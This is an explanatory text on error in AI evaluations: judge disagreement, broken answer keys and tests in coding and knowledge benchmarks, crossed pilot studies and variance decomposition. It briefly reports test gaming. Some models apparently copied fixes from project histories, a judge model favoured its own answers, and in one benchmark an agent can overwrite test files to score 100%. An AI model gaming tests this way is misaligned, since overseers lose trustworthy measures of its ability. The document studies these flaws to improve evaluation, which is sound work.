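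Raw agreement makes graders look more consistent than they are. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges graded 250 responses. The first flagged 21, the second flagged 19, and they agreed on 95.2% of the responses. They both flagged 14 responses and disagreed on 12. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the first judge on 91.6%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, and was 0.67 here, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

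Human disagreement also limits how well anyone can validate a judge. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people graded 90 possible violations, with two people grading each one. Pairs of people agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76), and the judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). The judge is nearly as consistent with people as they are with each other, which supports using it in place of one more human grader. But people disagreed on one case in nine, so their labels are not reliable enough to distinguish a specificity of 0.97 from one of 0.96.

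How an evaluator should handle disagreement between human graders depends on its cause. Sometimes one grader misread the response, and a third person can decide the rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that the instructions often allow several correct ratings. For example, one grader may count a chemistry fact from an encyclopedia as help with a weapon while another does not. A majority vote would hide this specification error, so the evaluator should rewrite the rule, without considering how the change would affect the score, and grade the responses again.

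Some disagreement will remain because people differ on what is harmful. The evaluator can then define the target as the majority verdict of graders, or as the average share of graders who would object, and collect several labels for each response. Either definition specifies what the correction should estimate, but the two can give different rates.

A grader may also be unable to judge a response, for instance because it cannot tell whether a synthesis route would work. Forcing a guess adds noise to the labels, so graders need a "cannot tell" option and the evaluator needs an expert to review the cases they set aside. Cases that the expert cannot settle resemble missing responses, and the evaluator can bound their effect in the same way. Suppose reviewers check the 95 flags and find 25 clear violations, 50 clear false alarms and 20 cases that they cannot settle. The flagged responses then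 contribute between 1.25 and 2.25 percentage points to the violation rate, and further grading by the judge will not narrow that range.

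## Error in answer keys and automated tests

In many capability tests, a program, not a judge, scores the model's work. It compares the model's answer with a key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives the same verdict every time. The verdict can still be wrong, because the key may contain a wrong answer, or the tests may reject correct code or accept faulty code. Sometimes the instructions omit a requirement that the tests check, so a model can follow them perfectly and still fail.

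All of these faults count as grader error. Each fault is part of an item, so it recurs every time that item is run. New items from the same source will probably have such faults at about the same rate.

### Tests that reject correct code

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gives a model the description of a bug and the code from before the fix. The hidden tests come from the programmers who fixed the bug. To build the set, engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, with three assigned to each, and discarded those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. Epoch AI later described the remaining error rate as relatively low.

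In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found material flaws in at least 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests enforced details that the description did not mention. One test file imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed immediately. In another 26, the tests checked features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the original fix had repaired three, and the tests checked all three. The remaining 7 flawed tasks had miscellaneous faults.

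The 59.4% applies only to the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the audit found flaws in 0.276 × 59.4% = 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share may be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Since o3 passed those consistently, few of them can have tests that reject every reasonable fix, but any number could have tests that accept bad fixes.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports far fewer unfair rejections. Maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 31 patches (proposed code changes) that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found valid work among the patches for only one task. With so few tasks, a true rate of up to 19% is still possible. The two studies also measured different things. OpenAI's engineers assessed whether the tests could fail a correct fix, while the maintainers assessed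 whether a particular patch was good enough to use, so they could reject a patch even if the test it failed was unfair.

### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Scores like these inform safety decisions at OpenAI. According to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety also adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard, partly to ground discussions of AI safety.

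OpenAI then audited the benchmark in two stages. First, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which resulted in 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) being judged broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Because the reviews covered only flagged tasks, they could correct the filter's false alarms but not find faults in the 445 tasks it had passed.

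Models can pass broken tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken one would score 72.6%. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least 7.7 points came from broken tasks. Tests that check too little explain part of this, but the agent review identified them as the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks. For the rest, either the review classified some sound tasks as broken, or the model met requirements missing from the instructions, by guessing them or by knowing the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which tests models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

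An independent audit had reported faults much earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that the most common fault was tests that check too little. One task was to provide a way to register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied an address. Another task's tests required a wrong result because they dated from a version of the software that still had the bug. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

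OpenAI's engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, only about a quarter of those they called broken. How each audit chose its tasks may explain the difference. A random sample includes many tasks that models pass, which is where weak tests cause scoring errors. A filter for suspicious failures will mostly find tests that are too strict.

### Tests that accept bad work

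METR mainly asked whether code that passes the tests is good enough to use. An earlier METR study had compared test results with reviews by its own staff on 18 harder tasks. In the new study, four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes that the projects had adopted, and accepted 68% of them.

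METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for this strictness. The adjusted rates were still an average of 24.2 percentage points below the models' automated test scores, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The published standard error of 2.7 points leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches. Those data are also consistent with a baseline of 55%, which would narrow the gap to about 16 points, or 81%, which would widen it to about 30.

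How much of the gap is grader error depends on the claim being made. Some of the patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, and better tests would have caught them. The maintainers rejected others for poor style, which the tests were not meant to measure. Style doesn't matter if the claim is only that a model fixes bugs, but leaving it out of the score is a specification error if the claim is that the model produces code a project would adopt. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so the study does not show that the models could not write acceptable code.

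Weak checks are common in benchmarks for agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular ones. Seven had faults in how they scored outcomes, and seven had faulty tasks, such as ones that allowed shortcuts or had become impossible. The table gives four examples.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
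| τ-bench, airline tasks | On impossible requests, an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the input numbers but not their shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one agent |

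The agent that did nothing on τ-bench outscored one built on GPT-4o, which solved 35% of the airline tasks.

### Wrong answers in the key

Expert-written answer keys can be just as unreliable. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions, each meant to have one clear, easily checked answer. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers (± 3.7 points). The exam's makers then checked a similar subset and found a rate of 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed.

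*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible answers. Other questions had several defensible answers. One required choosing a maximum number of load cycles for a metal fatigue calculation. One million and ten million are equally standard choices, but the key accepted only the answer based on ten million.

The way questions were selected may have raised the share with wrong answer keys. Phan and colleagues kept questions that leading models had failed, and models nearly always fail a question with a wrong key. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong keys, and that models can answer 80% of the other 95. The filter then keeps the 5 questions with wrong keys and only 19 with correct ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last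 Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, which gave them little chance to catch the errors.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam with help from experts and language models. They approved 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, which does not affect scores. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 points on text-only items whose question or answer had changed, and by about 8 to 12 points on the full text-only exam. The ratio of these two rises suggests that about a quarter of the text-only items had such changes.

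The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Models helped check answers and propose repairs, which could have moved the key towards answers that models tend to give. After the revision, Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the corrected questions and, by the same arithmetic, about 24% on the rest. But the corrected questions may be easier, and the rest include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong keys.

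A later version of the exam, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original among its legacy tests. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), followed in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

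### Why the same flaws matter more at high scores

If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that always gives the right answer scores 95%. A weaker model loses fewer points to the wrong keys, because it would have failed some of those items anyway. The table's figures hold if each model is equally accurate on all items and never gives the wrong answer that a faulty key marks as correct.

| True accuracy | Score | Share of recorded failures due to wrong keys |
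|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 17% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 71% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

When models score near the top, items with wrong answer keys can decide their ranking. Suppose that 5% of the items have wrong keys, and that model A gets 99% of the other items right and model B gets 98%. If neither model matches a wrong key, A leads by 94.1% to 93.1%. But if B matches the wrong key on 30% of the flawed items, because it has memorised the answers or makes the same mistakes as the question writers, it gains 1.5 points and overtakes A.

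When OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified, the best score was 80.9%, close to the 83.6% that a model would get by solving every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones. Any score above 83.6% requires passing flawed tasks, where success may depend on having seen the original fix.

### Auditing passes as well as failures

Auditors often start with the items that models fail, because checking a strong model's failures is a quick way to find bad items. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models on statistics exams, rechecked an item's key only if at most one model agreed with it, and found two wrong keys. This method cannot find a wrong key that two or more models agree with.

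Checking only failures also biases the corrected score upwards. Consider a benchmark of 500 tasks on which a model passes 400 and fails 100, a score of 80%. Suppose that the tests wrongly rejected 30 of the 100 failures and wrongly accepted 40 of the 400 passes. In general,

true score = pass rate × (1 − share of passes that are wrong) + failure rate × share of failures that are right.

If 80% of solutions pass the tests, and 90% of the passes and 30% of the failures are correct, the true score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. The original score is therefore 2 points too high. An auditor who checks only the failures will find the correct solutions among them and raise the score to 86%, which is 8 points too high.

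A better audit has six steps:

1. Run the reference solutions and an agent that does nothing. The reference solutions should pass every task and the idle agent should fail every one.
2. Write down what counts as correct work for each task, using only the instructions that the model receives.
3. Sort the model's responses into passes and failures, and draw a random sample from each group.
4. Ask two qualified people to judge each sampled response without seeing the test result or the model's name. A third person settles disagreements.
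5. Put the two error rates into the formula above. The same labels also give the sensitivity and specificity needed for the corrections in the previous section.
6. Repair or remove faulty items for every model under comparison, and regrade all the responses.

In the 500-task example, an auditor who can do 150 reviews should review about 110 passes and 40 failures. Errors are rarer among the passes, but there are four times as many passes as failures, so the passes contribute more uncertainty to the total. The corrected score would have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

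The sixth step has to apply to all models. If a developer removes only the faulty tasks that its own model failed, that model's score will rise even if the faults had lowered rival models' scores just as much.

An audit can also check items before any model has answered them. For *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading text, two people checked each of 150 items sampled from every part of the benchmark, and both approved 149 of them. If we treat those items as a simple random sample, a fault rate of about 3% is still possible. The reviewers also assumed that the source facts were correct, so the audit could not have found wrong answers caused by errors in the sources.

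In a safety evaluation, checking only the flagged responses makes the assistant look slightly too safe. In the running example, the judge missed a few violations, so a reviewer who examined only the 95 flagged responses would report a violation rate of 1.8% instead of the true 2.0%.

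## Measuring several error sources in one pilot study

A crossed pilot study runs a small sample of items under every combination of the factors that might matter, such as wording and judge. The evaluator can then estimate all the contributions to the error in one analysis and project the error of a larger evaluation before paying for it. Comparing wordings under one judge, and judges under one wording, gives results that are hard to combine, because the wording may matter more when the judge is strict.

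### Running a crossed pilot

Suppose an evaluator plans to test an assistant on 400 harmful requests and draws 50 of them at random for a pilot. The evaluator writes four equivalent wordings of the text around each request and chooses three judges. Every combination of request, wording and judge gets five runs, each with a new response, for a total of 50 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 3,000 graded responses.

All three judges grade answers to the same requests in the same wordings, so any difference in their overall flag rates cannot come from one judge getting harder requests. Suppose they flag 46, 80 and 113 of the 1,000 responses each one grades. These three rates have a variance of 0.00112, or a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points.

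Some of that spread is noise, because judges may disagree about particular requests (the item–judge interaction) and results vary between runs of the same combination (the residual). If the variances of these two sources are 0.01 and 0.02, they add 0.01/50 + 0.02/1,000 = 0.00022 to the variance of the judges' rates. Subtracting this leaves 0.0009, so the judges' strictness has an estimated standard deviation of 3 points. Similar subtractions give the variance components for items and prompts, and statistical software can estimate all of them together.

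The repeated runs are necessary. If one judge flags a response to a request and a second judge passes another response to it, the judges may disagree about that request, or the responses may have differed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that no analysis can separate an interaction from the residual when each combination has only one run. With five runs, if one judge flags every response and the other flags none, that points to a real disagreement.

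### Projecting the error of other designs

Education researchers faced this problem with exams, where a score depends on the student, the questions and the marker. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out their solution, generalizability theory, in a 1972 book. A generalizability study, such as the pilot above, first estimates the variance components. A decision study then uses them to predict the error of designs that nobody has run yet.

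The prediction divides each component by the number of independent draws that the design averages over. With N items, V prompts, M judges and R runs of each combination,

variance of the average = σ_item²/N + σ_judge²/M + σ_prompt²/V + σ_item×judge²/(NM) + σ_res²/(NVMR).

Suppose the pilot gives the components in this table, which would be plausible for a test in which the judges flag about 8% of responses. The last column is for an evaluation with 400 items, one prompt, one judge and one run.

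| Source | Variance | Share of the variance of a single score | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.04 | 56.3% | 8.5% |
| Judges | 0.0009 | 1.3% | 76.6% |
| Prompts | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Item–judge interaction | 0.01 | 14.1% | 2.1% |
| Residual | 0.02 | 28.2% | 4.3% |

Differences between judges account for very little of the variance in a single score but most of the variance in the average. Averaging over 400 items divides most of the variance components by 400, but it doesn't reduce the judge component, because the same judge's strictness affects every grade.

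The usual standard error is calculated from the spread of the 400 scores. That spread includes the item, interaction and residual variances, so the standard error is √(0.07/400), or 1.3 points. It cannot include variance from the judge or the prompt, because neither changes within the evaluation. The full standard error is √0.001175, or 3.4 points. If the judge and the prompt are random draws from those the evaluator might have used, the usual 95% interval contains the true average only about 55% of the time. With 800 items it would contain it about 42% of the time, because the interval gets narrower while the full standard error hardly changes.

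| Design | Graded responses | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 items, one prompt, one judge | 400 | 3.4 |
| 800 items, one prompt, one judge | 800 | 3.3 |
| 400 items, four prompts in rotation, one judge | 400 | 3.3 |
| 400 items, one prompt, three judges on every item | 1,200 | 2.3 |
| 400 items, one prompt, three judges with a third of the items each | 400 | 2.4 |

With one judge and one prompt, the standard error could never fall below 3.2 points, no matter how many items the evaluator added. Splitting the same 400 items among three judges gives nearly all the benefit of having all three grade every item, with no additional responses to collect or grade.

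The calculation changes when the aim is to rank models. If the same judge grades every model, a general tendency to be strict lowers or raises all the scores alike and drops out. What remains is the model–judge interaction, a judge's tendency to be strict with one model and lenient with another. Generalizability theory summarises the reliability of a ranking with a coefficient,

G = σ_model² / (σ_model² + error variance in comparisons),

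which would be 1 if all the differences between scores were real. Suppose a group of models has true rates with a standard deviation of 5 points, so σ_model² is 0.0025. Let the model–item interaction have a variance of 0.04, the model–judge interaction 0.0004 and the residual 0.02. With 400 items and one judge, G is 0.82. Doubling the items raises it to 0.84, and using three judges on every item raises it to 0.91.

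### The terms in Messing's model

Messing's total evaluation error applies this theory to pipelines of language models. The score for one run is the sum of an average, four main effects, five interactions and a residual:

score = μ + α_i + ρ_v + τ_h + λ_m + (αρ)_iv + (ατ)_ih + (ρτ)_vh + (αλ)_im + (ρλ)_vm + ε.

| Term | What it represents | Treated as |
|---|---|---|
| μ | The overall average | A constant |
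| α_i | How far item i lies above or below the average | Random |
| ρ_v | The shift that prompt wording v causes in every score | Random |
| τ_h | The effect of temperature setting h | Fixed |
| λ_m | The effect of model m | Fixed |
| (αρ)_iv | A wording changes the score on some items more than on others | Random |
| (ατ)_ih | Temperature matters more on some items | Random |
| (ρτ)_vh | Temperature matters more with some wordings | Random |
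| (αλ)_im | Models differ on particular items | Random |
| (ρλ)_vm | A wording suits one model better than another | Random |
| ε | What varies when everything else stays the same | Random |

A factor is random if the levels in the study stand in for a larger population, and fixed if the evaluator cares about those particular levels. Items and prompt wordings are random because the evaluator could have used others and wants a conclusion that covers them. Messing treats temperature as fixed because it is a deliberate choice with no natural population of settings, and because its effects are not linear. Models are fixed because they too are chosen deliberately and have no natural population.

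"Model" can mean either a judge or a system under test, because the equation describes one layer of the evaluation at a time. In grading, an item is a request together with a response, the prompts are the grading instructions, and λ_m is the strictness of judge m. In testing the systems, an item is a question and λ_m is the ability of system m. Because the equation doesn't combine the two layers, it cannot represent a judge that is lenient towards a particular system, such as one from its own family.

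For one named model at one temperature, the projected variance is

σ_α²/N + σ_ρ²/V + σ_αρ²/(NV) + σ_ατ²/N + σ_ρτ²/V + σ_ε²/(NVR).

The interactions with temperature are divided only by the number of items or prompts, because the evaluation runs at a single temperature. The interactions with the model have no separate terms, because they cannot be distinguished from ordinary differences between items or prompts when only one model is evaluated.

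This formula also omits the error from the judge's strictness, which can be large. In the 400-item example, treating the judge as fixed removes 0.0009 from the variance and lowers the standard error from 3.4 to 1.7 points. The smaller standard error is right for the claim that this judge would flag 8% of such responses. But most readers will want to know how many of the responses are violations, and for that question the judge's strictness is still a source of error. It now counts as bias instead of variance, like the interviewers' habits described earlier. Messing therefore asks evaluators to report, alongside the standard error, how much the result changes with each fixed choice.

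### Judges on a safety benchmark, items on a knowledge test

Messing first applied the method to AILuminate, the safety benchmark from the section on prompts. In the April 2026 version of the study, four models answered 36 of the benchmark's requests, three for each of 12 kinds of hazard. After three exclusions, 141 responses remained. Each of three judges then graded every response eight times for each combination of five versions of the instructions and three temperatures. The 50,760 gradings cost about $12.

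The judges called 94% of the responses safe, and they agreed unanimously on most responses. The variance came largely from a few borderline cases, such as a refusal that one judge considered adequate and another did not. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 43.9% of the variance of a single verdict.

In a later version, overall differences between judges account for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, differences between items for 20.8%, item–judge disagreement for 16.7% and prompt–judge interactions for 12.4%. The wording of the instructions by itself contributes less than 0.5%. Rewriting the grading prompt would therefore do little to make this average more precise if only one judge applied the prompt.

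The April version also compares the cost of different designs. Moving from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts and eight repeats, would cut it by only another 3% at 120 times the original cost.

On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, differences between items account for about 80% of the variance of the average, and prompts account for 2.7%. The test is graded with an answer key, so it needs no judge. Messing suggests that item differences may be the largest source of variance wherever answers are easy to check, and judge disagreement the largest wherever grading is subjective, but adds that this needs evidence from more kinds of task.

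On MMLU, Messing also simulated different ways to spend the same budget and found that the design chosen by projection halved the error. The gain depends on the size of the question pool, which was only 200. Once a design had used every question, the remaining budget could go only to repeats or new wordings, and new wordings helped more than repeats. The resulting 95% intervals contained the correct value at least 98% of the time, so they were somewhat wider than necessary. Ordinary 95% intervals contained it 91–93% of the time.

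On the AILuminate data, Messing found that ordinary 95% intervals had 80% coverage, compared with 93% for intervals from the full model. When language models rated political texts on a five-point scale, coverage was only 49% for ordinary intervals and again 93% for those from the full model. The intervals published by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, also reflect only the sampling of votes.

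Lower variance does not guarantee correct grades, so it is useful to compare them with human judgments. Nine people judged which country each of 50 responses about state institutions favoured, and three language models judged the same responses under 45 combinations of model, prompt and temperature. Single combinations agreed with the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over the judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80%, which was better than 73% of the single combinations but not the best of them. The judges tended to be wrong more often on responses where their verdicts varied more, with a correlation of −0.68 between variance and accuracy. An evaluator with few human labels could use most of them on these high-variance responses, with the weighting described earlier.

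Messing discloses ties to MLCommons, the organisation that publishes AILuminate, so outside replication would be valuable, even though the finding that judges cause most of the error does not obviously make the benchmark look better. The results do not describe AILuminate's official grades, which come from its own fixed group of evaluator models.

### Sharing the items among judges

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) worked out how best to divide grading among a panel of judges. Five models each answered the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ten times, and then all five graded every answer from 1 to 10. The judges' standards differed greatly. Answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest model, averaged 6.0 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them and 8.4 when Llama 3.3 70B did. Qwen gave its own answers an average of 8.0, which tied it for first in its own ranking,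 although it came last on the panel's average.

If K judges from a panel of K_tot grade every answer, the judges contribute

σ_judge²/K × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

to the variance of the average. This term does not depend on the number of questions, and it reaches zero when the whole panel takes part. With one judge and one answer per question, it made up more than 94% of the variance for every model.

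The method in the title assigns judges in rotation. Each answer gets one judge, and every judge grades the same number of answers, so the strict and lenient tendencies cancel in the panel's average. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a given number of grades, rotation has a variance no higher than that of random assignment or of having the whole panel grade each answer. They then checked how often each method put a different model in first place from the full panel, with five grades per question:

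| How the five grades are assigned | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge grades five answers | 51% |
| A random judge grades each of five answers | 33% |
| All five judges grade one answer | 27% |
| Five judges in rotation grade five answers | 20% |

The comparison counts only the cost of grading. Rotation here needs five answers to each question, while having all five judges grade the same answer needs only one. When the system under test is an agent that works for hours, an answer may cost far more than its grades, and the whole panel should then grade every answer. Rotation is clearly better when each question has one answer and the budget allows one grade for it, because it costs the same as using a single judge.

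All of these calculations use the average of the five judges as the reference. An evaluator who wants to generalise beyond the panel has to keep the judge term. In the 400-item example, splitting the items among three judges gives a standard error of 1.7 points when estimating the average of those three judges, but 2.4 points when estimating the average of suitable judges in general.

### Why published shares differ

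Three similar percentages from recent studies measure different things. Judges account for 43.8% of the variance in both the later AILuminate analysis and a multilingual study of summaries, and item–judge disagreement accounts for 43.9% in the earlier AILuminate analysis. The later AILuminate figure is a share of the variance of an average, while the other two are shares of the variance of single scores. The two 43.8% figures also concern judges' overall strictness, an source of error that adding items does not reduce, while the 43.9% figure concerns disagreement about particular responses, which shrinks as the evaluator adds items.

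The multilingual figure comes from *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026). Four open models judged texts in 27 languages using nine prompting strategies, which produced about 1.07 million scores. Across all tasks, the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in single scores, the prompting strategy explained 1.2%, and the interaction between them explained 5.6%.

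The results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The judge explained 43.8% of the variance for summaries but 0.6% for translations, where language explained 32.5%. Most of that language effect came from one dataset, the only one that used machine translations instead of human reference texts. Without it, language's share fell to 3.0% and the judge's share rose to 4.8%. Scores vary less when all the texts are good, so differences between judges make up a larger share of the total variance.

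The interaction also shows why the pilot should cross its factors. Translating the grading instructions into the language of the text raised the average score from Gemma 3 by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered the score from Aya Expanse by 0.32. Two evaluators who each tested the change with a different one of these judges could have drawn opposite conclusions. The nine strategies are not equivalent wordings in the sense of the earlier section, because they include asking for step-by-step reasoning and translating the text before grading it. The 1.2% therefore does not estimate the random error from wording.

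A study can also attribute variance only to the factors it varied. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where each observation is one model's score on one of six benchmarks. Differences between benchmarks explained 43% of the variance, the contributor who submitted the model about 9%, the model's architecture 4% and the type of deployment or tuning 2%. The residual was 15%. The study did not vary judges or prompts, so it could not estimate how much variance they contribute.

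Most of those shares are not measurement error. The 43% reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which don't affect rankings if every model takes all six. The contributor's share includes real differences in training data and methods. Hardy and colleagues describe that share as noise only for someone studying the effect of architecture.

The table sets the main results side by side.

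| Evaluation | Variance of what | Largest share reported | Important factors not varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, later version | The average score | Judges, 43.8% | Task pool |
| MMLU | The average score | Items, about 80% | Task pool |
| MT-Bench | The average score with one judge | Judges, over 94% | Prompts |
| Multilingual grading | Single scores | Judges, 8.7% | System under test, on most datasets |
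| Open LLM Leaderboard | One model's score on one benchmark | Benchmarks, 43% | Judges and prompts |

The published variance components for MT-Bench can be used to compare the two ways of reporting. Judges account for 18% to 29% of the variance of a single score, depending on which model wrote the answer, but for more than 94% of the variance of an average over 80 questions. An evaluator who saw only the single-score percentages would probably spend the budget on more questions.

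Each error source's share of the variance also depends on the scale used in the analysis. Messing analysed the yes-or-no safety verdicts with a linear model. A log-odds model, which suits such data better when nearly all verdicts are the same, raised the share due to item–judge disagreement from 44% to 87%. The order of the components stayed the same, but percentages from one test cannot be applied to another with a different violation rate. Evaluators should publish the variances themselves, with the number of items, prompts, judges and runs, so that others can calculate the shares they need.

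### Estimating a component from three judges

Three judges provide only three observations of judge strictness, however many responses they grade. If strictness follows a bell curve across judges, an estimated standard deviation of 3 points is compatible with a true one from about 1.6 to 19 points. The projected standard error of 3.4 points is therefore very uncertain.

Messing's results vary with the choice of judges. In an additional analysis, item–judge disagreement accounted for 23.8% of the variance with the original three judges, which included a smaller model, 28.3% with three open models, and 60.6% with three leading commercial models. The high figure for the commercial models suggests that mistakes by weak judges were not the only source of disagreement.

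The evaluator in the pilot could learn more for the same money by crossing 50 requests with three wordings, ten judges and two runs, which also gives 3,000 responses. Ten judges would narrow the range for the standard deviation between judges to 2.1 to 5.5 points, and two runs are enough to separate the interaction from the residual. It is hard to find ten judges that differ enough to count as separate draws.

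Messing's smallest recommended pilot has 30 items, two prompts and three repeats. Its 180 calls cost less than a dollar, but it is meant only to identify the largest component of error. A longer version uses three prompts and five repeats for the same number of items. Both versions use one judge, so for safety grading they can't measure variation between judges, the factor that ranked first in the AILuminate results. Messing does recommend using at least two judges on part of the data to obtain accurate intervals. In simulations, the projections identified the most useful design change 98% of the time, though the data were simulated from the same model that the analysis assumed. When a factor had only three levels, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 80–90% of the time. A bootstrap that simulates new data from the fitted model corrected this.

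Bayesian methods can use information from earlier evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) fits models in which runs belong to tasks, tasks to subject areas, and subject areas to a system under test. Through partial pooling, the estimate for each group moves towards the average of similar groups, and moves further when the group has little data. This keeps a task with ten runs from getting an extreme estimate by luck. The model also gives an interval for every level of the hierarchy at once.

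The structure can matter a lot. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model puts the overall figure midway between the two areas, with an interval that spans both. Which average is more suitable depends on how much coding the target population contains. The wide interval appropriately reflects the uncertainty in generalising from two subject areas to a third.

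Luettgau and colleagues also tested agents on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, with about ten runs per task. On most tasks the agents either always succeeded or always failed. A standard model of success rates fits such data badly, and a model that allows extra variation between tasks fit better. When most tasks give the same result on every run, more runs of the same tasks add little information.

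A Bayesian analysis needs a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and with only three judges the prior strongly affects the result. In the examples in *HiBayES*, several of the priors for differences between groups give about 95% probability to a standard deviation below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. The standard deviation among judges in the pilot above is about 0.4 on that scale, so applying such a prior to them would greatly lower their estimated variance and make the final interval too narrow. It would be better to base the prior on the spread among judges in earlier, similar safety evaluations.

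### Errors that every combination shares

A crossed pilot measures how much results change when the evaluator varies a factor, such as the judge. An error that stays the same in every combination adds nothing to any variance component. Suppose all three judges wrongly flag 3% of harmless responses and catch 90% of violations. For an assistant whose true violation rate is 2.0%, all three would report about 4.75%, so the pilot would estimate the variance between judges as near zero.

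Model judges appear to share errors. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 language models to rate the teaching in transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. They compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned. The models agreed with one another more than with the observers. Keeping only the lessons on which models were unanimous often worsened the match between their ratings and the estimates of pupils' learning.

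They also broke down the squared error against the learning estimates, which requires an outside criterion. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only about 15% of it. Some of the remaining error does not come from the models, because estimates of pupils' learning are noisy and a transcript leaves out much of what happens in a classroom. The study also concerns teaching, and judges may share less error when they grade refusals. Still, it is a clear example of agreement among judges being weak evidence that they are right.

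The pilot doesn't detect coverage error or contamination because all its items come from the same pool. Requests that the pool lacks are missing from every combination. Messing makes this point about coverage and leaves coverage error to a separate assessment. Contamination can even make a pilot look better, because an assistant that has learned to refuse a published request will probably refuse it in every wording and every run, which produces a very stable score.

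A pilot study's variance estimates also depend on how widely it varies each factor. A language model wrote the prompt variants in Messing's study by paraphrasing one original, and such variants may be more alike than wordings by different people. Messing therefore treats the estimated variance from prompts as a lower bound. If all the judges on a panel come from one developer, the estimated variance from judges is also best read as a lower bound.

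The evaluator can look for a shared grading error by having people label a random sample of the pilot's responses and applying the corrections described earlier. Checking for errors in the pool requires new items, including unpublished ones and requests of kinds that the pool lacks.

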